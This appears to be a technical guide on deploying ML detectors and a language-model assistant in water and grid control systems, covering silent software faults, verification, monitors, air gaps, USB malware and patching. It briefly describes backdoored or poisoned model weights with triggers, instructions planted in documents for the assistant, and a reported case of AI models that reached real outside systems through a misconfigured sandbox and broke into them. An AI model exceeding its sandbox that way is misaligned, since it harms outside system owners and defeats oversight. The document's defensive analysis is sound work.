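| Exporter | It replaces an operation with one that behaves differently for some readings | Proof that the file matches the trained model | Comparing both on normal, faulty and extreme readings |
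| Optimiser and compiler | They merge two calculations incorrectly | Proof that each change preserves the result | Switching optimisation off, or repeating the comparison afterwards |
| Inference runtime | It gives a wrong result only after a particular earlier input | Failure analysis and a limit on running time | Long tests on the pump station's computer, or a runtime small enough to review |
| Operating system | It stalls the program while the screen still shows "safe" | Guaranteed response times | A separate timer that raises an alarm when no fresh result arrives |
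| The utility's own scaling code | It applies one sensor's range to another sensor | Worked examples | A few readings that an engineer has scaled by hand |

All of these faults could go unnoticed in a quick test on normal data, because the detector would still correctly return "safe". According to ONNX's security documentation, loading a model doesn't validate it, so the utility has to run the format's checker as a separate step. The project doesn't yet consider its own reference implementation safe for production use on untrusted inputs, but the utility can still use it in the workshop for comparison with the runtime it installs.

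### What a good record in use can show

A utility might hope to skip this work because thousands of organisations already run the same software without trouble. The formula behind the SIL testing times applies to operating records too. For confidence C and a constant failure rate r, the failure-free hours needed are

T = −ln(1 − C) / r

Showing with 95% confidence that software meets the SIL 2 limit of one failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without a failure (342 years for one device). If one failure occurs during that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

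Popular software accumulates operating hours quickly, since 125,000 computers running all day would add up to 3 million. But users who report crashes may not report a runtime that returns a slightly wrong number, so a lack of reported failures can mean that nobody checked the results.

Each new version also restarts the count of operating hours. If fifty utilities ran the same runtime and its developers released a new version every three months, each version would collect only 109,500 hours. With no failures, that supports a claim of about one failure per 36,500 hours, which isn't enough even for SIL 1. The developers could argue that most of the code hasn't changed, but they would have to show that the changes can't affect the rest. They can hardly make this argument for the model's weights. Adelard warns that a change to the data, the model or the training process can introduce errors that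 seem unrelated to the change.

A record is also weaker evidence about software that someone uses in a new way. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (*Interoperability in Deep Learning*, 2023) converted two groups of models to ONNX and compared each model's outputs before and after. Among real models from a public site, 20 of 1,605 (about 1%) behaved differently after conversion, compared with 320 of 3,544 (9%) among artificial models with unusual combinations of operations. Other people's experience is therefore some reassurance to a utility with an ordinary network, but not to one that has invented its own type of layer.

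Quiet hours are even weaker evidence for a detector, because only attacks test whether it can catch them. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten attacks, a detector would have to catch 29 in a row, and few utilities will ever face that many real ones. Staged attacks can substitute for real ones only if they resemble what an attacker would do.

### Silent defects in frameworks, converters and compilers

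Silent faults are common enough to justify checking every link. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines PyTorch's compiler, which rewrites models to make them run faster. Of 296 faults that PyTorch's developers gave high priority in a year, 57 (about 19%) made compiled models return wrong results without a crash or warning. Only crashes were more common, and only slightly. One such silent fault kept the language model OLMo from training properly.

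The team studied 116 of these defects in detail. Typical triggers included extreme values, unusual settings and repeated compilation after the model's internal state had changed. Extreme values are a particular worry for the water utility, because its detector matters most when the readings are abnormal. Five existing testing tools together found only 33.8% of the defects in the team's benchmark. A new tool, which uses a language model to alter existing tests, then found 23 more defects in recent versions. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

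Some faults depend on what the software did earlier. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) collected 135 candidate faults of this kind, before filtering, from the public fault reports of PyTorch, JAX, TensorFlow and MindSpore. A test that restarts the program for every input would miss such a fault, but a pump station that runs the same program for months could encounter it.

Automatic testing is difficult because the right answer depends on the operation, the input and the context. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that no universal test for correctness can catch every silent fault. Testers therefore usually compare two versions of a calculation that should agree.

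Exporters and optimisers often fail this comparison. Jajal and colleagues also analysed 200 past failures of the exporters for PyTorch and TensorFlow. The exporter crashed in 56% of them, and in 33% it produced a model that looked valid but computed something else. In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) ran the ONNX Optimizer on 130 published models. It crashed or produced an invalid model in 12 cases, and in 34 cases the optimised model's outputs differed from the original's. Text models were mostly unaffected. The researchers traced the problems to 15 faults, 14 of them previously unknown. A detector with 43 inputs is fast enough without this optimiser, so the utility can leave it out.

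Runtimes and compilers have similar problems. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) found 56 previously unknown faults in two weeks of automatic testing, 16 in ONNX Runtime and the rest in the compiler TVM. Developers had confirmed 42 of the faults, 33 of them in optimisation steps. Most faults of this kind may at least be noticeable, since 55 of the 72 that an older tool, *NNSmith* (2022), found in comparable software caused crashes. The other 17 gave wrong results.

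These figures show that faults of the kind in the table occur in practice and that standard test tools miss many of them. They are not failure rates, because researchers searched for faults using unusual models and settings, and a project with many users and an open fault list will collect more reports than a neglected one.

### The quality of code written around the model

A utility may also reuse the code around a model from a research project. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Karvat Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026) checked 178 public projects for recognising objects around self-driving cars. Only 13 (7.3%) were free of both critical programming errors and high-severity security flaws. In 69 projects, the code caught errors and carried on without reporting them. A program written like this could fail to load its trained weights and still appear to be working.

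A project's popularity, measured by the number of stars users had given it, had almost no correlation with its number of errors (0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1). Projects that ran automatic checks on every change were easier to maintain, but only 7.3% did so.

These were research projects, and the team checked them with general-purpose Python checkers, which can flag harmless code. The team did not test the projects against a safety coding standard. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, is closer to a product. Karvat Camara and colleagues cite an assessment of Apollo against the software guidelines of ISO 26262. The assessment found significant gaps, especially in modules that rely on deep-learning libraries for graphics processors.

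### How closely the installed model must match

Different software rarely produces exactly the same numbers, because computers round after each step and adding the same values in a different order can change the last digits. If identical results were required, the utility would have to reproduce the training computer's exact software and hardware behaviour in the pump station. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) propose a more practical test, in which engineers work out how far the installed model's outputs can differ from the trained model's before it would fail a requirement that the trained model met, then measure the difference.

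The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tried this on two small networks trained in Keras, one that estimates a helicopter's weight and one that estimates the loads on it. For each network, the table gives the largest difference from the trained model, measured on 4,288 test samples for weight and 2,000 for loads.

| Number format in the installed model | Weight model (limit 0.008) | Load model (limit 0.015) |
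|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The 32-bit versions passed by a factor of more than 10,000, including the ones that ran on a processor made for embedded equipment. The 12-bit and 10-bit versions failed. (Valot and colleagues also list two load-model versions as failing at a difference of 0.01, which is below the stated limit, so rounding or an error may have affected those entries.)

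The same reasoning works for the water detector. If the installed network's copies of the readings never differ from the trained network's by more than d, the detection error ε changes by at most

2d√ε + d²

Suppose the readings are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the alarm threshold is 0.01. When ε is at the threshold, a difference of 0.0000007 changes it by no more than 0.00000014, which is too little to matter. A difference of 0.03 could change ε by 0.0069, more than two-thirds of the threshold, and could hide an attack. The utility should therefore keep 32-bit numbers, which has no drawback on a network this small.

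In the converter study, Jajal and colleagues counted any difference of 0.0000001 or more as misbehaviour. Even Valot's successful 32-bit versions would fail that test, so some of the differences counted may have been harmless rounding. Both studies compared models only on samples, so an input outside the sample could still produce a large difference. The utility's sample should therefore include failed sensors, staged attacks and readings at the ends of each range.

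### Fewer operations and simpler code

The easiest way to reduce the work is to use a plain network. The detector can work with only multiplication, addition and one simple curve applied to each result. Valot and colleagues used two open-source code generators, and both could handle the load model, which is built this way. Neither supported the weight model's memory cells, which carry information from one time step to the next, so engineers had to rebuild that model by hand in SCADE, a commercial tool.

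One of the two generators, ACETONE, converts a description of a trained network into C, a language that safety engineers have long experience reviewing. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, explain that each layer becomes its own piece of sequential code, so a reviewer can match the code to the network. Engineers can also calculate an upper limit on the code's running time. In the pump station, this code replaces the general-purpose runtime, and the training framework stays in the office.

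ACETONE accepts only trained networks that pass data straight from input to output, and the board's memory limits their size. Its new multi-core version is meant for larger networks, but cores sharing memory can delay each other, and the researchers covered these delays with a safety margin instead of analysing them. The detector runs every 15 minutes and needs only one core. Nobody can review the weights in the generated code by reading them, so the comparison with the trained model is still necessary.

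### A safety profile for ONNX

Code generators need an exact description of the model, and ONNX doesn't fully provide one. Valot and colleagues found that some of its definitions lack critical details, and that it doesn't specify what happens when a result is too large for its number type. For example, the largest value a signed 8-bit integer can hold is 127, so one runtime might compute 127 + 1 as −128 and another as 127, and both would comply with the format.

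A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is writing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-critical use. Its aim, according to Jenn's *SONNX*, is to give each model a precise and unambiguous meaning, so that tools can translate the model without changing it. Members include Airbus, Thales and ONERA, according to *Dependable AI*, a statement by Critical Software, which also takes part. The group is also building a reference implementation, proved correct. Developers could test faster runtimes against it, which would give them the independent correct answers that most testing lacks.

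An offshoot, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, reports early results. For each operation, the researchers write a description in words, a mathematical definition and a detailed implementation, then use a tool called Why3 to prove that the implementation matches the definition. They then extract C code from the verified implementation. So far the work covers a limited set of operations, and the example network is a logistic regression, far simpler than the detector. The proofs don't cover the compiler that turns the C code into machine instructions. A utility can't buy a finished product yet, but it can already avoid operations that are unlikely to be included in the profile.

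### Comparing two independent runtimes

The utility can run the detector both in ONNX Runtime and as the C code ACETONE generates, give both versions the same readings, and investigate whenever their results differ by more than rounding can explain. It doesn't need to know the correct result to make this comparison. Because the network is so small, the utility could even run both versions permanently in the pump station.

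Comparing the two versions only finds faults that they don't share. If both start from the same ONNX file, an exporter fault will make them give the same wrong result, so the utility should also compare them with the original Keras model. All three would still give the same wrong result if the training data were bad, or if the utility's own code had mixed up two sensors before the readings reached any of them.

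### Proofs about networks, and proofs written by AI

A formal proof can cover inputs that no test has tried, but as Fink and colleagues explain, most tools for neural networks only check a small region around one chosen input. Some tools track all the outputs a region could produce, but they overestimate the range, so they may fail to confirm a property that is true. Exact methods avoid this but become too slow for large networks. The best tools combine the two approaches and divide difficult regions into smaller ones, but their running times can grow exponentially. An engineer who wants to cover every state in which a tank is overfull may have to split the problem up and accept that some parts stay unproved.

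Proofs are harder when they must cover behavior over time. The detector averages its error over 45 minutes, but an engineer can treat the last three sets of readings as one input with 129 values. This works because the detector's answer doesn't influence the next readings. If an alarm stopped the pumps automatically, each answer would change the plant's later readings and so affect the next answer. Many of the tools for verifying such feedback loops only cover a fixed number of steps.

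AI can now write machine-checked proofs, which removes some of the expert labour that made them unaffordable for ordinary software. A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) presents Accord, a system that builds machine-checked proofs that C code meets its requirements. The researchers tried it on code that includes encryption software from Contiki, an operating system for small connected devices, looking at memory safety, whether parts of a program fit together, and whether functions compute the right result. C code generated from a small neural network would be a natural next candidate, since it is short and repetitive.

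These proofs, too, cover only the properties someone chose to state, so code that is proven never to read outside its memory may still miss attacks. They also apply only to the exact version of the code that was checked, so the utility has to make sure it installs that version.

### Bounding the model with conventional equipment

All of these methods reduce the evidence needed for the model's software. A different design can remove most of the need for that evidence by having a simple conventional device keep the plant safe whatever the model does. The safety case then depends on that device. Adelard's report for the UK nuclear regulator distinguishes three kinds of monitor that might do this.

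| Monitor | What it watches | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Environment monitor | Whether the inputs are within the range the model was built for | Each reading can be normal while the combination is new to the model |
| Health monitor | Signs of uncertainty inside the model | It usually relies on the model itself, and a "confidence" value is not a probability |
| Behaviour monitor | Whether the outputs stay within safe limits | It can't recognise a wrong output inside the limits |

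A behaviour monitor works well when every output it lets through is safe. Suppose a model chooses pump speeds to save electricity. A conventional controller can cap the speed, and a float switch can stop the pumps when the tank is full. If engineers have shown that every permitted combination of speeds is safe, a silent fault in the runtime wastes electricity but doesn't cause an overflow. Adelard points out that a random number generator would pass the same safety test, so the utility still has to show that the model is worth having. Tighter limits make it easier to show that the system is safe, but they leave the model less room to be useful.

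The detector is harder to monitor because it has only two outputs, "safe" and "under attack", and both are always permitted. The timer in the pump station can show that the program is running, and range checks can catch a broken sensor. But no simple device can recognise a missed attack, because a monitor that could tell whether "safe" was true would itself be a better detector.

The utility can still use the detector if a missed attack leaves the plant no worse protected than before. The float switch prevents an overflow with or without the detector, provided that it has its own wiring and doesn't take its level reading from the network the attacker controls. It doesn't prevent contamination, which needs a separate safeguard, such as laboratory samples. If the utility cuts inspections because it has a detector, the plant may be less protected than before. Adelard describes how staff come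 to rely too much on a system that did well on easy cases.

Checking the output is the only realistic approach for the control-room assistant, because nobody can produce conventional safety evidence for a large language model and the software beneath it. This works when the assistant proposes an action, such as a switching sequence, that grid software can simulate and reject if a line would overload. Adelard notes that the model may be wrong most of the time, as long as the check reliably picks out the good proposals. The check needs accurate data, because a simulation with an outdated line rating can approve a dangerous plan.

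Simulating the assistant's proposals does not reveal what it has left out. If it summarises the night's alarms and omits the important one, there is no proposal to simulate and nothing on the screen looks wrong. Staff should therefore keep the original alarm list in view and treat the summary as a convenience.

### Open tools, commercial tools or in-house code

The utility can choose between four ways of putting the detector into service.

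| Route | Main cost | What the utility still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| General framework and runtime, with full safety evidence | Specialists' time, probably years of it, and again for each new version | The data, the model and the installation |
| General framework for training, generated C code in the plant | Reviewing the code and comparing it with the trained model | The same, and the code generator's output |
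| Specialised commercial tool | Licence, training and perhaps rebuilding the model by hand | The same, and whether the tool's evidence covers this use |
| Code written in-house | A programmer's time and an independent reviewer's | The same, and the programmer's mistakes |

Commercial code generators aren't necessarily more accurate than open-source ones. In Valot and colleagues' tests, code from SCADE and from the open-source generators differed from the trained models by the same tiny amount. The customer pays for evidence about how the tool was developed and for a company that will answer questions about it. Neither covers how the model was trained, and the team still had to compare the SCADE version with the original, partly because people had rebuilt the model by hand.

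Writing the code in-house is practical for a model of this size. A network that compresses 43 readings to 20 values and expands them again has 1,720 weights and 63 other constants. A programmer can write the calculation in well under a hundred lines of C, and a second engineer can check it in a day. One programmer could not write a replacement for the assistant's runtime, which has to manage billions of weights across several processors.

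For a detector that only advises, generated or in-house C code with a conventional float switch is probably the best value. The utility avoids the commercial tool's licence and keeps the unverified framework out of the plant, so it doesn't have to retest the pump station when the framework gets a security patch. The commercial tool would be easier to justify if the model itself had to carry out a safety function, because an assessor would ask for evidence that the tool provides and a small utility would struggle to produce. Even then, using a float switch for that function would usually be cheaper than the assessment.

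## Full isolation: what it stops and what still gets through

Isolation limits who can reach a model, unlike a float switch, which limits the harm a faulty or compromised model can do. In full isolation, also called an air gap, the system has no network connection to anything outside its site or zone. Data can cross the boundary only if a person carries it, for example on a USB drive.

A definition of full isolation has to cover radio as well as cables. An older definition, which NIST also uses, requires that two systems have no physical connection and that people move any data between them by hand. In 2022 a working group on website certificates discussed adding the words "or wirelessly" (Josefowitz, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, 2022). Without those words, a pump station with a cellular modem could count as isolated.

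An operator also has to define where the boundary runs. A pump station with no outside link may still let every controller and laptop inside it reach the detector. A boundary around a whole utility is harder to draw because, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), control centres and remote stations typically communicate over outside lines or radio. A utility with thirty pump stations can therefore isolate each station separately, but it can isolate them all together only if it controls every link between them.

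### What operators mean by "air-gapped"

| Arrangement | What can cross without a person carrying it | What holds back the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network | Anything that the links to other networks allow | Nothing, unless the operator adds a firewall or gateway |
| Firewall | Traffic that its rules permit, in either direction | Rules in software, which someone can change or get wrong |
| One-way gateway pointing outwards | Data leaving the site | Hardware that has no path back in |
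| Full isolation | Nothing | The absence of any link |

Operators who call a plant "air-gapped" often mean that a firewall separates its network from the office network. Most plants probably did have a real gap once. ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian government's cybersecurity centre, writes that OT networks were traditionally isolated but now connect to business systems. NIST's glossary entry for *logical perimeter* uses the term differently, to mean the point where a responsible person reviews information before it goes to other users.

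A one-way gateway is closer to full isolation than a firewall is, because a wrong setting cannot reverse the data flow. But the 2026 guidance *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, stresses that such a gateway controls only the direction of the data. If it lets data in, a malicious file can pass through as easily as a harmless one.

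### The paths one by one

The table applies when the isolation is real and the model runs inside the boundary. A hosted model runs outside it, so an operator that chooses full isolation has to install its assistant locally.

| Path of influence | Effect of full isolation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remote queries to the model | Closed | No link exists to carry them |
| Remote changes by the supplier | Closed | An update arrives only when staff install it |
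| Theft of data or weights | Narrowed | Someone or something has to carry the files out |
| Malicious code in an approved update | Narrowed | The code gets in but can't contact the attacker |
| Text planted in documents for the assistant | Narrowed | The text has to be in a file that staff bring in |
| Poisoned data or weights brought in at installation | Untouched | They are already part of the model |
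| Removable media | Untouched | Staff need them to move any data |
| Maintenance laptops | Untouched | They connect inside the boundary |
| Insiders | Untouched | They already have access |
| False readings from sensors outside the fence | Untouched | The plant needs those readings |

Isolation stops an attacker from querying the installed model, but the attacker can still practise on another copy if the model is open-weight or the supplier has sold it to other utilities.

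On an isolated computer, malicious code in an update is much less useful to an attacker if it depends on the network. The LiteLLM malware would have had nowhere to send the passwords it stole, and a backdoor that makes an agent download a script would fail. However, an inference runtime altered to always return "safe" when a certain tank was full would need no outside contact.

Isolation also makes it harder to activate a backdoor in poisoned weights when the trigger is a rare string, because an attacker has to get that string across the boundary. If the trigger is a substation's name, however, staff will type it during normal work.

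Isolation can increase traffic on some of the paths it leaves open. The NCSC guidance warns that an infected laptop may spread malware across a production network, and advises operators to check whether their contracts let suppliers switch from remote support to site visits. After that switch, each repair that a supplier used to make remotely brings another technician, and probably another laptop, inside the boundary. If the network has no internal divisions, anyone inside can reach much of it.

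### Sensors outside the fence

An isolated detector still depends on readings from equipment that may be in a field several kilometres away. A sensor's signal wire carries data in automatically, even though it isn't a network connection in the usual sense. Many sensors don't authenticate their readings, so anyone who reaches a sensor may be able to forge its readings. NIST describes remote sites where a padlock may be the main protection for network equipment. An attacker who cuts the padlock could get into part of the OT network.

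Kravchik and colleagues designed their poisoning attack for an attacker who can't enter the protected network between the controllers and the control room, but can replace a sensor, reprogram it, influence it from outside or send false data along its cable or radio link. Extra sensors help less against an attacker than against breakdowns, because the sensors usually stand together, have the same protection and come from the same supplier.

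Isolation makes this attack harder to plan, because the attacker relies on knowing the detector's weights and retraining schedule, which an outsider would have trouble getting from an isolated site. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule can partly compensate by injecting the false data repeatedly at longer intervals.

### Stuxnet and the malware that followed

Stuxnet, the best-known attack on an isolated site, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010. Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems* mentions the common belief that US and Israeli teams were behind the attack. Stuxnet could spread from a USB drive without the user starting a program, because of a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files.

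It was probably not the first malware to cross an air gap. SecurityWeek reported that a sample of another tool, USBStealer, dates from 2005, although nobody described the tool publicly until 2014.

The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malware frameworks then known to target isolated networks. In the more common design, the attacker first infects an office computer with internet access. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the drive. When an employee takes the drive to the isolated network, the malware runs there, collects files and hides them on the drive. Once the drive is plugged back into the office computer, the malware sends the files to the attacker. A few frameworks involved no internet-connected computer, and ESET concluded that someone on site had helped in those cases.

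All 17 malware frameworks in the study used USB drives, attacked Windows, and carried out some form of espionage. The study counts Stuxnet as espionage because it also collected engineering files. More than three-quarters of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or Windows' automatic start feature to infect the isolated computers or spread between them. About half could only carry information out, so the attacker could not send new commands once the malware was inside.

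These common features partly reflect how ESET selected its cases. ESET counted only malware with a hidden way to communicate across the gap, which excludes malware that gets in and does damage without sending anything back. A water utility would worry more about that kind of malware than about spying. Isolated computers also send no reports to security companies, and several of the frameworks had been active for years before anyone exposed them. The true number of cases is therefore probably higher than 17, and ESET's sample may not be typical of the rest.

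Later attackers have used the same route. VPN Central's *North Korean APT37 Ruby Jumper Campaign Targets Air-Gapped Systems* describes how a North Korean group targeted Arabic-speaking users with five new tools, two of which turned USB drives into a two-way channel for commands and stolen data. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, listed the campaign among current threats in a March 2026 newsletter and advised readers to restrict removable media.

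Malware can also be on a computer before the operator disconnects it. IntelFusions' *Backdoor surge pushes East Asia up industrial malware ranks* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky blocked malicious files or programs on 19.17% of the industrial computers it monitored in the third quarter of 2026. In East Asia's electric power industry the share was 41.82%. Much of the rise in East Asia came from XRed, a backdoor from 2024 that spreads through infected files and altered drivers. Kaspersky thinks users set it off by opening infected files already stored on their computers. A blocked file is not a successful attack, and few of these computers can be fully isolated, since they report to Kaspersky. But an old infected file would work just as well after the operator disconnected the computer, and perhaps better if the virus scanner no longer got updates.

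### Leakage by sound, light and radio

Researchers have found many ways to get data out of an isolated computer without using a removable drive. For example, a program can vary the speed of a fan, flicker an indicator light or make a cable emit faint radio signals, and a nearby receiver can pick up the pattern. Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has demonstrated many of these methods.

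ESET found no confirmed use of these covert channels in a real attack. Some sightings had been alleged, but nobody had published a case reviewed by other experts. The study is five years old, though the North Korean campaign also relied on USB drives. Attackers have good reason to prefer a drive, because the covert channels generally require malware on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby. An attacker who has used a drive to install malware can usually get data out the same way.

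How much such a channel could carry matters more for one of the running examples than for the other. Suppose it manages 1,000 bits per second. A small detector with 1,783 weights and other constants, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes

1,783 × 32 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 57 seconds

to leak. A language model with 8 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes

8 billion × 16 ÷ 1,000 = 128 million seconds, or about four years.

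Sending one full set of the detector's 43 readings over a slow channel would take less than two seconds, so the channel could keep up with the plant indefinitely. This would matter to a nuclear operator with a determined foreign adversary. For most water utilities, it is more sensible to follow ESET's advice and deal with USB drives and the other methods attackers have already used before spending money on shielding.

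### Isolation that exists only on paper

Undocumented connections are a more common problem than exotic leaks. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counted about 134,000 computers and devices running industrial control services on the public internet in early 2026, roughly 4% more than in 2024. More than 40,000 were in the United States. About 70% of the total were on consumer or mobile networks, which operators often use for pump houses and other unstaffed sites. Someone who finds such a device may be able to identify only the phone company, so a warning may never reach the utility.

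Other counts differ considerably. Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026) reports that the security-ratings company Bitsight found an average of around 170,000 exposed devices a month in 2025 across 15 industrial protocols. Counts also depend heavily on the scanner. In an older comparison by the SANS Internet Storm Center, three services found about 54,800, 33,000 and 6,300 devices using the same protocol, Modbus. Some of the systems scanners find are decoys set up to attract attackers. The trend also varies by product. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* found that exposure of four products that had interested Iranian attackers fell by between 2.8% and 30.9% from June 2025 to March 2026.

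Some of these owners surely believed their devices were isolated, but the counts don't show how many. On 30 July 2026, according to Censys, CISA warned that attackers were getting into exposed controllers, changing passwords to lock out staff and altering network addresses to cut the devices off. The attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, and the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency reported incidents in at least seven states. CISA said that operators, suppliers or installers may have added cellular modems that are not in any records and that routine scans miss. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes another campaign against water systems whose controls were reachable from the internet.

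AI developers have made the same mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them online and they broke into real outside systems.

An operator should therefore test its isolation instead of relying on a network diagram. NCSC says an unsecured radio link may not appear on a diagram, although it is part of the network's edge. Scanning the utility's own internet addresses is useful but will miss a modem that uses a phone company's address. Someone has to open the cabinets and look, and the accounts department can check whether the utility or its contractors are paying for SIM cards that nobody can locate. A technician can also try to reach an outside address from the detector's computer. Staff should repeat these checks after each supplier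 visit, particularly if the equipment has built-in AI that may need the internet.

### Which outsiders isolation keeps out

For the water utility's detector, isolation mainly stops attackers who work entirely over a network. Without it, an attacker who broke into the SCADA system could falsify all 43 signals. In tests by Erba and colleagues, this generally hid attacks better than falsifying the signals of a single controller. In an isolated plant, the attacker has to go to the sensors in person, and reaching all 43 takes far more work.

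Isolation does little to reduce a supplier's control over a detector that the utility trained itself, because no supplier controlled that model before. The maintainers of its framework can still pass on a fault in the next version that staff install. A contractor who handled the training archive keeps any influence over the model gained that way, and anyone who can tamper with a roadside sensor can still influence the detector.

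The control-room assistant gains more from full isolation. Its supplier can no longer read staff questions, change the model overnight or switch it off, and a foreign government can't do these things through the supplier. The operator's own government can still order it to stop using the model. Remote attackers can no longer query the assistant or plant instructions by typing them into a login page on the internet.

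Full isolation does not stop attacks by people who influenced the assistant before it was installed, including its developer, anyone whose text reached the training data, and the company that fine-tuned it on grid examples. It also does not stop attacks through the maintenance reports that staff load into the assistant every week, whether the contractor who supplies them is dishonest or has an infected computer.

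## What isolation costs, and partial isolation as an alternative

Cutting a plant's outside connections keeps many attackers out, but it also delays security fixes and prevents the plant from using remote experts and hosted AI models. These drawbacks are small for the water utility's detector, which the utility trained itself and can run on a laptop. They are much larger for the control-room assistant, because a language model needs powerful hardware and the software around it needs frequent fixes. An operator can avoid some of these drawbacks by letting selected data cross the boundary.

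### Late security repairs

Operators of OT install repairs slowly even without isolation. Security teams often have to test a patch to avoid crashes, and many patches require downtime, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide written with four other US agencies, discourages patching outside planned maintenance periods unless the danger of an attack is unusually high. ("Zero trust" means checking every user and device, even those already inside the network.)

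Isolation adds a wait for the next delivery. Suppose staff carry updates into the plant every P days and test each one for T days. A repair released on a random day waits between 0 and P days for a delivery, so

average wait = P/2 + T

longest wait = P + T

If patches are delivered every 90 days and testing takes 30 days, a repair takes 75 days on average (45 waiting for delivery and 30 in testing) and up to 120. Testing the patch first on a copy outside the plant doesn't shorten the average delay, because the tested patch still waits an average of 45 days for the next delivery.

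| Time between deliveries | Testing | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 75 days | 120 days |
| 90 days | 5 days | 50 days | 95 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days |
| 1 day (connected site) | 30 days | 30.5 days | 31 days |
| Special delivery on the day of release | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |

Testing therefore takes up 30 of the 75 days at the isolated site and almost the entire wait at the connected one. If 20 relevant flaws become public each year, the isolated site has about 20 × 75/365 ≈ 4 known, unrepaired flaws at any time. Without testing, it would have between two and three.

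Attackers now need far less time than this. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models the published patches for 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Claude Mythos Preview used the patches to work out how to take full control of a computer through eight of the flaws, at a cost of about $2,000 each. It would have finished all eight before a typical managed fleet received the update. In a 2020 analysis, attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

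Open-weight models can do similar work. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that GLM-5.3 used published Firefox fixes to produce working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. According to Digital Today, attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after the flaw was disclosed. A utility could easily build its assistant with a tool like this.

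A site that attackers can't reach may still be right to wait. Let q be the chance that an untested patch disrupts the plant, and a the number of attacks per day that would reach the unrepaired flaw. If a failed patch and a successful attack would do equal harm, and testing catches every bad patch, testing is worthwhile when

q > a · T

As an invented example, suppose one patch in 200 would cause a disruption, so q is 0.5%. If an attacker would reach the flaw once in 1,000 days at a connected site, delaying the patch for 30 days of testing adds a 3% risk of attack, six times the risk of disruption that testing removes. At an isolated site where someone brings in suitable malware once in a century, the same delay adds only 0.08%, about a sixth of the risk removed. Isolation can therefore make a month of testing worth the added risk.

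The argument fails if the system isn't actually isolated or if the flaw is in software that opens files from USB drives. *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, warns that the machines that scan removable media for malware may go without updates, so staff should update those machines first. If a patch has to wait, CISA recommends restricting what the vulnerable computer can communicate with, monitoring it more closely, or blocking the known attack elsewhere in the network. NCSC uses the term "self-established obsolescence" for equipment that an operator could update but leaves vulnerable, for instance because the plant can't stop running.

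### Models that fall behind the plant

A model can become less accurate when the plant changes and the new data no longer resemble its training data. CISA and its partners call this drift, but give no figures for how quickly it happens. A calculation for the water detector shows how a single change could matter. Suppose the readings run from 0 to 1, the alarm threshold is 0.01, and a new pump makes five of the 43 readings differ by 0.3 from the network's copies of them. Those five readings alone produce an error of

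(5 × 0.3²) / 43 ≈ 0.0105

The detector would then give a false alarm whenever the new pump ran normally. Staff might raise the threshold to stop these alarms, but the detector would also miss some real attacks.

Isolation doesn't cause drift, and it need not delay retraining, because the utility can retrain a detector this small inside the boundary. But a utility that bought its detector may have to export new readings, wait for the supplier to retrain the model, then bring it in and test it, which could take several months on the delivery schedule above. The assistant is easier to keep current, because the utility can add new procedures to its document store.

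CISA and its partners advise operators to monitor a model's outputs for drift and to set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI control. The water utility could, for example, stop relying on its detector if false alarms rose from the usual one a day to three a day for a week. In an isolated plant, someone on site has to count the false alarms.

### Less monitoring and outside help

Many companies pay outside specialists to watch their computers for signs of intrusion. CISA notes that most monitoring software needs a connection to its vendor's servers, which isolated networks often prohibit. Staff can instead record network traffic with passive taps, which listen without sending anything, and analyse it with free tools. OT networks change little from day to day, so unusual traffic is fairly easy to spot, but a small water utility may have nobody to look for it at night.

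A supplier's engineer who could have diagnosed a fault remotely in an hour may need a day to reach the site. In a national crisis, many operators would want the same engineers. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises operators to check that their service contracts give them priority, and to make sure they can disconnect and carry out the first stage of recovery with as little outside help as possible.

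### Local hardware and the gap between open and closed models

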